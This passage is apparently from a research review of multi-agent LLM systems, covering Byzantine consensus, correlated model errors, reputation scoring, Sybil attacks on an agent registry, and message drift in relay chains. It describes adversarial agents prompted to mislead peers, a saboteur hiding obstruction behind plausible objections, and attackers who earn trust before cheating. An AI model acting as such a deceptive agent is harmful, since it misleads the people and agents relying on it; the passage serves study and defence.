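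The faulty agents were also easy to filter out. Their prompts told them to push the group towards very high or very low numbers, which trimming removes, and they didn't know about the filter. The filter worked even with more faulty members than the bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that exceeding the bound means only that some adversary could defeat the group. They add that a cleverer adversary could propose numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

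In both experiments, a faulty agent had to send the same number to every peer. The generals' problem is hard because faulty members can send different messages to different peers, so the models failed at a much easier problem than the one in the theorem. All the honest agents could see the same list of numbers, and if each had adopted the middle one, they would have agreed immediately, however many members were faulty.

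This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows that a correct algorithm exists when the group is large enough. The theorem also assumes that reliable members follow the algorithm, and these agents weren't given one. The honest agents in Anand and Pappas's experiment were told only to move "toward the bulk of the other proposals". That assumption therefore fails, but the remedy works, at least against weak adversaries.

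Stronger models do better when no member is faulty. In *AgentsNet*, agents in 27 networks of 4 to 16 members had to agree on 0 or 1 by messaging only their neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash always agreed, and GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 67% for Llama 4 Scout. Choosing between two values is easier than choosing among 51, and copies of one model may lean towards the same value from the start. Even so, the low success rates of the small Qwen models probably understate what current models can do.

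### When members fail together

To use any of these bounds, a builder has to choose B, the largest number of faulty members the group should tolerate. A builder who expects members to fail independently may set B far too low. Suppose each agent answers 10% of questions wrong, and a group of seven can tolerate two wrong members. If the errors are independent, three or more members are wrong on only 2.6% of questions. If all seven are copies of one model and always err together, all seven are wrong on 10% of questions.

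Adding members helps only when their errors are independent. A group of thirteen can tolerate four faulty members, and with independent errors, more than four are wrong on about 0.6% of questions. If the thirteen are copies that always err together, all of them are still wrong on 10% of questions. Real copies fall somewhere in between because their output varies.

Different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came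 from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Part of this overlap may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right answer, and the test will count them all as wrong. Some questions also have wrong answers that would tempt anyone.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. But errors can correlate even when forecasters don't share a mistake. If three forecasters sensibly give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three are off by 80 percentage points. The comparison with humans is also limited because the human range comes from earlier research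 on different questions.

These studies compared different models, and copies of one model probably share more errors. The closest case to copies is a pair of Llama models in Kim and colleagues' data, one of which adds image processing to the other's language model. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

Lamport and colleagues point out that using majority voting to tolerate faults relies on all working processors producing the same output from the same input. LLM agents can break this assumption by giving different answers to the same question. They can also satisfy it by all giving the same wrong answer, in which case the agreement algorithm would work correctly but the group would agree on that wrong answer.

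Mixing models from several companies should help somewhat, but it can create a new problem. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families into groups with no faulty members. The open models had 20 to 35 billion parameters. In one game, the group had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In another, it had to vote out members until only a few remained. Each agent could message two peers per round, and no agent gained from favouring its own family.

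When agents didn't know which model family the others belonged to, the groups succeeded 96% of the time. When the prompts named each agent's family, success fell to 81% and the groups used 55% more tokens (the units of text that models process). Agents tended to agree with others that had the same label, even when the labels were false, so they were responding to the labels rather than to similarities in how the models write. A builder can mix models and avoid both problems by hiding the family labels from the agents.

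### Agreeing on plans and answers

Most groups of LLM agents have to agree on something more complicated than a number, and simple trimming can fail even on a short list of numbers. Suppose agents for four hospitals are dividing six pallets of storage among gloves, masks and gowns. Three honest agents propose 4–1–1, 1–4–1 and 1–1–4, each using all six pallets, and a faulty one proposes 1–1–1. For each item, the proposals are one 4 and three 1s. If the agents drop the highest and the lowest, they agree on one pallet for each item and leave half the storage empty.

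This example is adapted from *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013), which requires the result to be a weighted average of the honest proposals. Such an average would always use all six pallets. The paper proves that a synchronous group with B faulty members needs at least (d + 1)B + 1 members in total to agree on a list of d numbers, or 3B + 1 if that is larger. With two faulty members, a group needs at least seven members to agree on one number and 23 to agree on a list of ten.

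Text answers have no highest or lowest value to drop, so newer designs have agents score them. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, each agent writes an answer, then scores its own and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1. It discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to F of them, but only if they score below its own. F is the number of faulty neighbours the builder expects. The agent then revises its answer using the rest. With seven agents and six rounds, this takes 91 model calls per question.

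The guarantee is weaker than the one for numbers. If the network has enough links, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But each agent scores the answers itself, so an agent that misjudges them may discard the correct ones.

The researchers compared this method with one in which agents report their own confidence. They tested both on 30 commonsense questions, using four copies of GPT-5, two of GPT-4o and one adversary, all connected to one another. Most of the honest agents ended with the right answer 83% of the time with the first method and 17% of the time with self-reported confidence. The adversary always claimed full confidence, so the attack targeted the weakest point of the self-reporting method.

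A test on problems from a mathematics competition used four honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries. On 93% of problems, most of the honest agents ended with the right answer under the new method, compared with 10% under the rival method. But all four had answered every problem correctly before any discussion. The new method limited the damage from talking to the adversaries, but a majority vote before the discussion would have been right every time.

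In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) have worker agents answer the question independently and separate evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria, such as logical consistency. For each answer, the system combines the evaluators' scores using the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so a few extreme scores can't move the result far. The system then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

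This system chose the correct answer to 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, compared with 64 and 50 for two systems in which members vote on a leader's proposal. However, Jo and Park didn't run those two systems. They assumed that the leader would propose an answer from further down the evaluators' ranking, and much of the gap may come from that assumption.

In one example with eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer with six faulty evaluators added. With seven, it chose the faulty worker's answer, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. The faulty workers in these tests inserted advertisements and changed numbers in their answers, so an honest evaluator could easily spot these answers.

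Ordinary mistakes are harder to spot, especially if the evaluator would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues found that language models overrate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that match their own. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. In Jo and Park's example, the eight honest evaluators came from four companies, but one worker's wrong answer still scored 83.0, higher than two of the five correct answers. Trimming numbers doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't require judging which number is right.

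## Do agents learn whom to trust, and act on it?

A filter that trims extreme numbers treats all members alike, regardless of their past behavior. Agents that interact repeatedly can also use their partners' track records. If hospital B has sent fresh stock in eight of the last ten weeks, hospital A's agent has some basis for predicting whether B will do so next week.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turn such a record into a score between 0 and 1:

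(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

Eight good deliveries and two bad ones give a score of 9/12, or 0.75, which estimates the chance that the next delivery will be good. A stranger starts at 0.5, and one good delivery raises the score only to 0.67. With 80 good and 20 bad deliveries, the score is 0.79, closer to the raw rate of 0.8. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the record. The curve narrows as evidence grows, so an agent can also tell how far to rely on the score.

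Partners' behavior can change, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The system multiplies all the old counts by this factor before adding each new report. With a factor of 0.9, B scores 0.66 if its two bad deliveries were the latest and 0.79 if they were the earliest.

A classical agent then automatically applies a decision rule to the score. In the bulk order, A gains by joining if B is at least 75% likely to join, so a score of 0.75 for keeping such commitments is just enough for A to join. An LLM agent instead has to read the score and decide how to use it.

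### Asking other hospitals

A can also ask hospital C about B. Jøsang and Ismail discount C's reports by C's reputation, then add them to A's own counts. Suppose C has made eight good deliveries and two bad ones, which gives it a score of 0.75. If C reports ten good deliveries from B, A counts them as 2.5. This method assumes that a reliable supplier also gives reliable reports, but C could ship excellent stock and still lie to help a friend.

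TRAVOS, which Luke Teacy and colleagues published in 2006, judges witnesses by their earlier reports instead. A relies on its own experience of B if it has enough, and otherwise asks other agents. Suppose C reports nine good deliveries and one bad, a score of 0.83. A looks up the earlier times C gave a hospital a score between 0.8 and 1, and counts how A's own dealings with those hospitals went. If nine out of ten went well, there is a 68% chance that the true success rate was in that range, so C's report gets a weight of 0.68. If only five out of ten went well, the weight is about 0.01. TRAVOS then uses the weight to move the report towards the estimate A would have with no evidence. At a weight of 0.68, C's nine good deliveries and one bad count as about 3.7 and 0.8, and at 0.01 they count for almost nothing.

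FIRE, a model by Dong Huynh, Nicholas Jennings and Nigel Shadbolt from the same year, combines four sources of evidence about B: A's own experience, witnesses, references that B collects from past partners, and general rules about roles, such as that hospitals in one network usually deal fairly with each other. Scores run from −1 to 1. Each source's weight is the importance the designer gives it, multiplied by a measure of reliability that rises with the number of ratings and falls when they disagree. If B scores 0.2 from A's own experience, with a weight of 0.6, and 0.8 from witnesses, with a weight of 0.9, the combined score is (0.12 + 0.72)/1.5 = 0.56. B will naturally show only flattering references, so a sensible designer gives them little importance.

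### Faking, spending and dropping a good name

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious.

A single betrayal of this kind barely changes the score the formula gives. A partner with 100 good deliveries scores 0.990, and one theft lowers that to 0.981. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on expensive deals, which would warn the next buyer but would come too late for the first victim.

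An agent can also escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. With two good deliveries and five bad ones, B scores 0.33, so it gains by registering again as a stranger, which scores 0.5. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed such "cheap pseudonyms" in 2001. If new names are free, established agents have to treat all newcomers, even honest ones, worse than they treat one another. Otherwise, an agent could cheat and start again without losing anything.

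Suppose an established hospital earns 3 a week from the trade, a newcomer on probation earns 1, and trade is almost certain to continue. If B cheats for 5 and takes a new name, it earns 2 more than usual that week, then 2 less in each week of probation, so one week of probation is enough to deter it. But a good reputation attracts bigger orders, and if B can make 53 by cheating on one, probation has to last 25 weeks.

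*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this tension in AI-agent markets. A better and longer record brings an agent more business, which gives it both more to lose and more to steal. The agent keeps comparing the value of carrying on with what it could gain by cheating now, minus the cost of starting again. A deposit that it forfeits for misconduct makes cheating less attractive, but also makes honest work more expensive. Sellers can also escape the complaint-based penalties described earlier by starting again under a new name, which has no complaints against it.

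When anyone can create new names freely, one party can also pose as many, which John Douceur called the Sybil attack in 2002. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. Discounting witnesses carefully doesn't prevent them. Under the TRAVOS rules above, a witness with no history gets a weight of 0.2, because with no evidence every success rate is equally likely and the range from 0.8 to 1 is a fifth of the whole. A hundred invented hospitals that each report nine good deliveries and one bad would still raise trust in an unknown B from 0.5 to 0.71.

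### Finding the saboteur without outvoting it

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested whether LLM agents can form trust scores and use them. In their framework, TASMAN, five organisations negotiate a project with five issues, each with four options. A deal needs four of the five votes. Every party privately scores the options and has a minimum total it should accept. One party secretly wants no deal and hides its obstruction behind plausible objections. The four honest parties could always have outvoted it, because every game contained at least seven deals that met all four of their minimums.

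Each game lasted up to 15 rounds. The same parties played 20 games in a row, and the researchers ran this series ten times in each condition. After each game, every agent updated a private trust score for each of the others, and only these scores carried over to the next game. The researchers compared three ways of scoring. In the first, the model counted good and bad acts, and a program applied the beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9. In the second, the model filled in a rubric of five measures, such as how often a party's vote helped block a deal that was one vote short of passing. In the third, the model chose its own criteria.

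The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini already reached deals in over 94% of games, which left little room for improvement. Models without reasoning often accepted deals below their own minimum.

Both models identified the saboteur quickly. By the fifth game, in groups with two hard bargainers (honest parties that hold out for more than their minimum), the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments under every method. Over all 20 games, Gemini identified it 98% of the time with free scoring, while Grok did so only 75–89% of the time. The rubric worked well for Grok but worse for Gemini. With the beta formula, both models identified the saboteur 89–96% of the time, so it is the safest choice for a builder who doesn't know which method suits a model.

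The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal. Ranges cover the three scoring methods. "Guidance" means the prompt explained what the scores meant and how to use them in proposals and votes.

| Model and group | No scores | Scores only | Scores with guidance | Random scores with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 47.0–53.0 | 45.0–50.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 43.0–48.5 | 42.5–52.5 | 33.5 |
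| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 41.0–46.5 | 50.5–53.5 | 46.5 |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 35.5–45.0 | 58.0–68.5 | 55.5 |

Scores alone never raised agreement significantly. When guidance was added, Grok's groups reached deals 9 to 23 percentage points more often than groups without scores. Gemini judged its partners at least as well as Grok on average but gained less, and guidance made little difference to its results. Part of Grok's gain may not come from knowing the saboteur, because guidance with random scores also added 10 points in the groups with one hard bargainer, though that increase could be due to chance.

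Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of trust the *trust–agreement gap*, which is the difference between the agreement rate a model reaches with its trust scores and the highest rate it could reach with the same scores under any instructions. Nobody can try every instruction, so they measured a lower bound by taking the scores that Grok had formed without guidance and giving them to Grok agents with guidance. In groups with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, so better use of the same scores would have prevented 30–47% of the failures. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of guidance, because without guidance all three methods led to fewer deals than no scores at all, although one fell short by only half a point. Compared with groups without scores, the gain was 16 to 20.5 points. In groups with two hard bargainers, the gap was small and could be zero.

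The agents' private reasoning suggests how they lost value. In a typical failure, one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting against a deal that suited every honest party. With two hard bargainers, this happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and in up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but noticed in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome. One agent wrongly reasoned that the deal would fail "regardless of my vote" because a distrusted party was bound to reject it, but a deal survives one rejection.

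So the classical method of estimating trust carried over well, but the agents made poor use of its estimates. *CoopEval*'s weak results for reputation look similar, since agents there also had their partners' records and used them poorly. TASMAN's saboteur was fairly easy to identify, though, because it obstructed in all 20 games and kept the same name.

### Picking the reliable peer

Trust also matters when an agent can't check an answer for itself. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a multiple-choice question, along with its peers' answers to that question and to five earlier ones. The earlier answers weren't marked right or wrong, so the agent had to work out which were right.

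When models got all of this at once, they largely ignored the history. The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models to answer correctly with two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, then swapped the peers' roles for the final question. A model that relied on track records should have done much worse after the swap, but the models' accuracy dropped by at most 5.4 points when they could see the peers' reasoning. They were still following their peers, since accuracy fell by 38 to 64 points when both peers were wrong.

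Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first sees only the history and names the most reliable peer. It then gets its own summary, the new question and the peers' answers. In the harder tests, one of four peers was always right and the other three argued for wrong answers. The table shows how often each model named the right peer, which guessing would do 25% of the time. Each range covers versions with and without the peers' reasoning.

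| Model | General questions (MMLU-Pro) | Hard science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98–100% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 90–92.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 85–90% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 97–99% | 50–52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82–87% | 40–42% |

The larger models needed no extra training. When Gemini 3 Flash had to rely only on its peers' answers to the general questions, it was right 84.4% of the time without the history and 97.8% with the two-step method. Extra training that rewarded the small models for naming the right peer had uneven benefits. On the same questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 83.3%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 84.4% to 82.2%. The science test had only 40 questions, so one answer changes the score by 2.5 percentage points.

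Once the models relied on peers' records, a trusted peer could mislead them. When the reliable peer gave a wrong answer and a previously unreliable one gave the right answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the science questions fell from 97.5% to 35.0%. GPT-5-mini's fell only from 85.0% to 75.0%, perhaps because it checked the answers more carefully. Any agent that follows the peer with the best record can be misled this way, including one that uses the beta formula. In a related test where all four peers were wrong, asking Gemini to work out its own answer first raised its accuracy from 35% to 55%.

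Models also differ in how much they expect strangers to give back. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, showed 20 models five past exchanges in a trust game and asked what share of the money the next recipient would return. A program generated five new exchanges from the answer and repeated the question, 30 times in all. With repetition, the predictions drift towards what the model assumed before it saw any exchanges. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human average, a return of 37%, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected less. Two agents may therefore judge the same record differently unless a program calculates the score for them.

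### Reputation under attack

In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent has a built-in watchdog that checks incoming messages and keeps a beta reputation score for each sender, giving less weight to older evidence. The watchdog accepts another agent's report about a sender if it already trusts that agent or if the report is close enough to its own view. Messages then go to agents with good scores. The researchers tested this on general-knowledge questions and told some agents to mislead the rest.

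| Truthful and adversarial agents | Accuracy with reputation | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 4 and 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| 3 and 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 2 and 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% |

The system works even when most members are adversaries, because its scores depend on what the watchdog finds and not on a vote. The watchdog therefore has to recognise a bad answer. It runs on the same model as the agents, so it might miss an honest mistake that they all share.

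These adversaries did not try to earn trust first, but *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included attackers that behave well until they have a good reputation. MiniRep combines the answers of ten agents, three of them malicious. It weights each agent by its record and by a check of its current answer, done partly by a small language model, and it caps the total weight of agents that run on the same model. MiniRep averaged 62.0% correct over 112 attack conditions with 100 mathematics problems each, against 54.4% for the best rival, the beta system.

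Without any attack, MiniRep led its best rival by almost the same margin, 66.8% to 59.3%. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from checking answers, which helps whether or not any agent is cheating. On programming tasks, against attackers who had first built up a good reputation, MiniRep beat the best rival in five of eight conditions and tied in two, but never led by more than three tasks in 100. Zhang and colleagues argue that classical reputation doesn't transfer to debates among LLM agents, because nobody observes what each agent contributed to the final answer. Their programming results give this little support, since MiniRep averaged 78.2% under attack and the older EigenTrust system averaged 77.9%. The agents also didn't debate in these tests, because every method combined the same pre-recorded answers.

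### What stands behind a name

MiniRep requires fixed agent names and information about which agents run on the same model, but an open market guarantees neither.

The beta formula also assumes that each partner has a fixed probability of success (ElSalamouny, 2009). TRAVOS makes the same assumption, and also assumes that a witness's accuracy doesn't change. Forgetting allows for gradual change, and so does FIRE, which gives recent ratings more weight.

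An LLM agent can change completely from one week to the next while keeping the same name, because its owner may switch to a cheaper model, edit the prompt or wipe the memory. *The Memory Curse* showed that even changing how much history the prompt includes can be enough to alter an agent's behavior. If B has made 100 good deliveries and its new model ships only old stock, the plain beta score takes 101 bad deliveries to fall below 0.5. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 it takes seven, but the system then never has more than about ten deliveries' worth of evidence about any agent.

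*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) makes the same criticism of EigenTrust and similar systems, which assume fairly stable identities and don't account for replaced code. Such systems could reset or discount an agent's record whenever its model or prompt changes, but that would penalise honest upgrades and would work only if owners reported changes or somebody could detect them.

Researchers have begun to measure whether an agent stays the same. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) allows an agent's particular attributes to change as long as they stay within the same general class. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether a deployed agent keeps to a written description of its identity when its underlying model or host can be replaced. Across models, agents left out some parts of the description, and the wording of the prompt affected the results. Neither paper measures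 reliability, since an agent could describe itself perfectly and still ship old stock to a buyer.

### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and for recording feedback about them. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May.

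| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

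The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account for less than the price of a stamp. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and ratings can be almost any size. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Under the beta formula, one ordinary bad report after 1,552 good ones would lower the score by less than 0.001.

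Each identity is also a transferable token, so a buyer could acquire an agent's name and past feedback. The designers meant the registry to hold raw data and expected others to build systems that filter the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that no such system exists yet.

*AgentValve* (2026) limits the damage a false reputation can do. Agents state how much they will risk on one another, and payments have to stay within those limits. Suppose the honest hospitals are together willing to risk $500 on B and everyone B vouches for. Even if B creates a thousand agents that vouch for each other without limit, B and those agents together cannot draw more than $500 from the honest hospitals. The cap also holds if B's owner replaces the model B runs on.

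## What changes when messages are in ordinary language?

A reputation score is useful only if agents agree on what the reports behind it mean. Designers of agent communication languages tried to ensure this. The first such language that many projects shared was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which came out of a US defence research programme in the late 1980s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA (2002), later standardised another, usually called FIPA-ACL. In that language, hospital B's agent could tell hospital A's agent that it has 40 boxes of gloves to spare like this:

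```
(inform
  :sender   (agent-identifier :name hospital-B)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name hospital-A))
  :content  "spare (gloves, 40)"
  :language Prolog)
```

The first word gives the type of message. The standard has 22 types, including *request*, *propose*, *agree* and *refuse*, and gives each a formal definition. Agent i may *inform* agent j of a fact φ only if

B<sub>i</sub>φ ∧ ¬B<sub>i</sub>(Bif<sub>j</sub>φ ∨ Uif<sub>j</sub>φ).

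Here B<sub>i</sub>φ means that i believes φ. The rest means that i doesn't think j already has a view on φ, whether firm or tentative. The message is meant to make j believe φ too, but whether j does depends on how much j trusts i.

B's agent therefore misuses *inform* if it doesn't believe it has 40 boxes. A footnote in the standard excludes agents that might not want to be sincere, although the theory of cheap talk is about these agents.

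*A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Singh, 1999) repeats an objection Singh first made in 1998, that nobody can reliably determine the beliefs of agents built by different people. Most programs don't contain a list of beliefs, so any claim about what they believe is an interpretation. Even if two programs store "40 boxes", they may use that entry so differently that we couldn't say they believe the same thing. A standard therefore can't rely on rules about beliefs, because it needs a test that shows who broke it.

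Singh instead proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. If B's agent quotes a price, B has to honour it for a stated period and quote the same price to everyone who asks in that time. Anyone with the message log and sales records can check this without looking inside B's program.

Singh's objection still holds between organisations that use LLM agents, though it has less force inside a company that runs all its own agents. Researchers can read the reasoning that an LLM agent writes out and some of the model's internal activity, but in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' test on broken promises, neither gave clear evidence of what the agent intended. A also can't read the reasoning of B's agent. B's owner can, but would gain from a false message. If B rents its model from a company that keeps the internals private, even B's owner can't inspect them.

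Commitments suit LLM agents better than beliefs do, but ordinary language makes a commitment harder to identify. If B's agent writes "we should be able to manage 40 boxes by Friday", A may take this as a promise when B meant it as a forecast. In FIPA's language, B would have had to label the message as either *agree* or *inform*.

### Errors that resending can't repair

In the classic model of a noisy channel, a message is a string of symbols, and noise flips or deletes some of them. Suppose each digit of an order has a 10% chance of arriving wrong. If A sends every digit three times and B takes the majority, B can go wrong on a digit only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens

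3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of the time. More copies lower the risk further. A can also add a check digit calculated from the rest of the order, so that B notices most errors and asks for the order again.

Suppose A's orders go through a relay agent, which rewrites them for B. A's agent writes, "Please send 40 boxes on Wednesday, unless our depot delivery has come by then." The relay tells B, "A needs 40 boxes on Wednesday. Its depot delivery hasn't come yet." Both sentences are reasonable on Monday, but the relay has left out the condition. The depot delivery arrives on Tuesday, B ships anyway, and A has 40 boxes too many.

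Resending doesn't help here. If the relay sends its version three times, B gets three identical copies, and any check digit will match because the relay calculated it from its own words. Asking the relay for three fresh paraphrases may not help much either, because a model rewriting the same sentence probably tends to repeat the same mistake.

The agents need a way to check that messages are understood as intended. B's agent could tell A directly what it is about to do: "40 boxes leave on Wednesday, whatever happens at the depot." A can object if that isn't what it meant. The relay could also forward A's original words along with its summary.

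### What happens over many retellings

Researchers have measured this kind of drift with versions of the game of telephone, in which each player passes on what the previous one said. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass texts along chains of 100 agents, telling each one to "share the important parts". One text was a 195-word news article with 26 details about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. Averaged over 100 chains, the final version kept 8.8 of those details in about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 retellings. The city's name always survived, while hedges, quotations and percentages were among the first details to disappear.

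A second experiment found that retelling can make a message more or less confident, depending on how confident it was at the start. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 retellings, all ten had a similar, moderate tone, and their range on a ten-point scale of assertiveness had shrunk from 4.8 points to 0.6. An agent at the end of such a chain could learn almost nothing about how sure the first writer had been. People who read the final versions of texts in these experiments found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

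Much of this loss comes from the instructions, because agents told to share the important parts leave out the rest. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested agents that were told to pass on everything. Each chain began with a short brief containing twelve invented facts, such as a name, a deadline or a prohibition, and each agent saw only the previous agent's message. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six retellings in each of the five formats tested.

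A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost far more. The table shows the percentage of facts preserved word for word in 50 briefs. JSON is a common format for structured data.

| Format | After one retelling | After six |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact exact | 94.7 | 81.5 |
| Free prose | 87.3 | 70.7 |
| JSON with six fixed headings | 84.2 | 80.0 |
| Lines of subject, predicate and object | 83.0 | 64.5 |
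| Lines of label and value | 72.5 | 59.3 |

The small model dropped many facts when it converted the prose into JSON, but after that the fixed headings helped preserve most of the remaining facts. The other two structured formats did worse than free prose. Over six retellings, none of the three did better than ordinary prose with an instruction to be exact. Builders therefore can't assume that structured messages preserve more facts than sentences.

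Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the small model's third retelling. The wrong name survived to the sixth retelling in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the right name did when Zeng didn't change it. The error didn't measurably damage the other eleven facts. No agent could have corrected it, because nothing else in the brief contradicted it. An error that contradicted another fact might have been easier to catch, but Zeng didn't test one.

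These two studies differ in their models and texts as well as their instructions. An experiment in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) varied only the instruction. It repeated a test from *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024), in which a chain of 15 agents retold a story, with a prompt telling them to be as accurate as possible. The researchers ran 100 chains with that instruction and 100 without it. Without it, the story's similarity to the original fell by about 0.011 more per retelling, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In another 100 chains, the prompt told agents to be as inaccurate as possible. These didn't differ significantly from the chains with no accuracy instruction, but the estimate was so uncertain that this is only weak evidence that the two behave alike.

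*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the result as a warning to researchers who use LLMs to simulate human rumours, because the accuracy reported in the earlier study came from the prompt. The result is encouraging for someone building a relay, because one line of the prompt slowed the drift. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) also found that restrictive prompts and less random output reduced distortion in chains of translations.

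The effect may be a different size in current models, because the re-run used a version of GPT-3.5. The re-run's similarity score also compares general meaning, so a message that changed 40 boxes to 400 might still score well. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's news chains, similarity to the original was still about 0.78 after two-thirds of the details had disappeared.

The direction of change also depends on the task. The Gemini agents shortened their text, while the agents in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality*, whose prompts asked them to paraphrase, tended to expand theirs. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) also found that the tone and length towards which texts drifted depended on the instructions and the model. Drift is therefore a risk when agents use ordinary language, but its rate isn't fixed.

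### Information that arrives and goes unused

A chain of agents can end in a bad decision even when no message lost any information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates three possible faults: the type of report may leave out something the decision needs, the sender may pick the wrong facts, or the receiver may fail to use what it gets.

Their example of the first fault also applies to the hospitals. Suppose A's agent knows which of two connectors its ventilators take, and B's agent knows which one it has shipped. If both types are equally common, each agent's honest estimate of the chance of a match is 50%. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they would know whether the connectors match if they exchanged the types instead. Chu and Shen tested 60 cases that also involved capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave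 the right answer in 44 cases, while forwarding the specifications to an LLM gave it in all 60.

A short report can also contain all the information a decision needs. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being faulty, and two agents each have an independent sensor that is right 70% of the time. If both sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports a 70% chance of a fault, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds gives 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or a probability of 84%. An agent that had seen both readings would reach the same figure. In Chu and Shen's version, with three private sensors and a shared inspection, two Qwen models' reports combined to give the exact probability in all 32 patterns of readings.

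In a test of how agents choose which facts to send, one agent had an error code and another had a manual of up to 64 entries. With only 64 tokens for messages, sending as much of the manual as would fit led to the right answer in 74 of 100 cases. When the first agent sent the code before the other replied, both Qwen models were right every time. Writing the manual more compactly worked equally well, even when the first agent didn't send the code. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, gained nothing from the chance to send the code first, because it left the code out in 32 of its 50 exchanges.

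In the clearest case of unused information, Qwen3.5-27B received all 1,024 entries of a manual but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. A better channel would not have helped, since nothing had been lost in transmission. With a larger allowance for reasoning, the model answered all 25.

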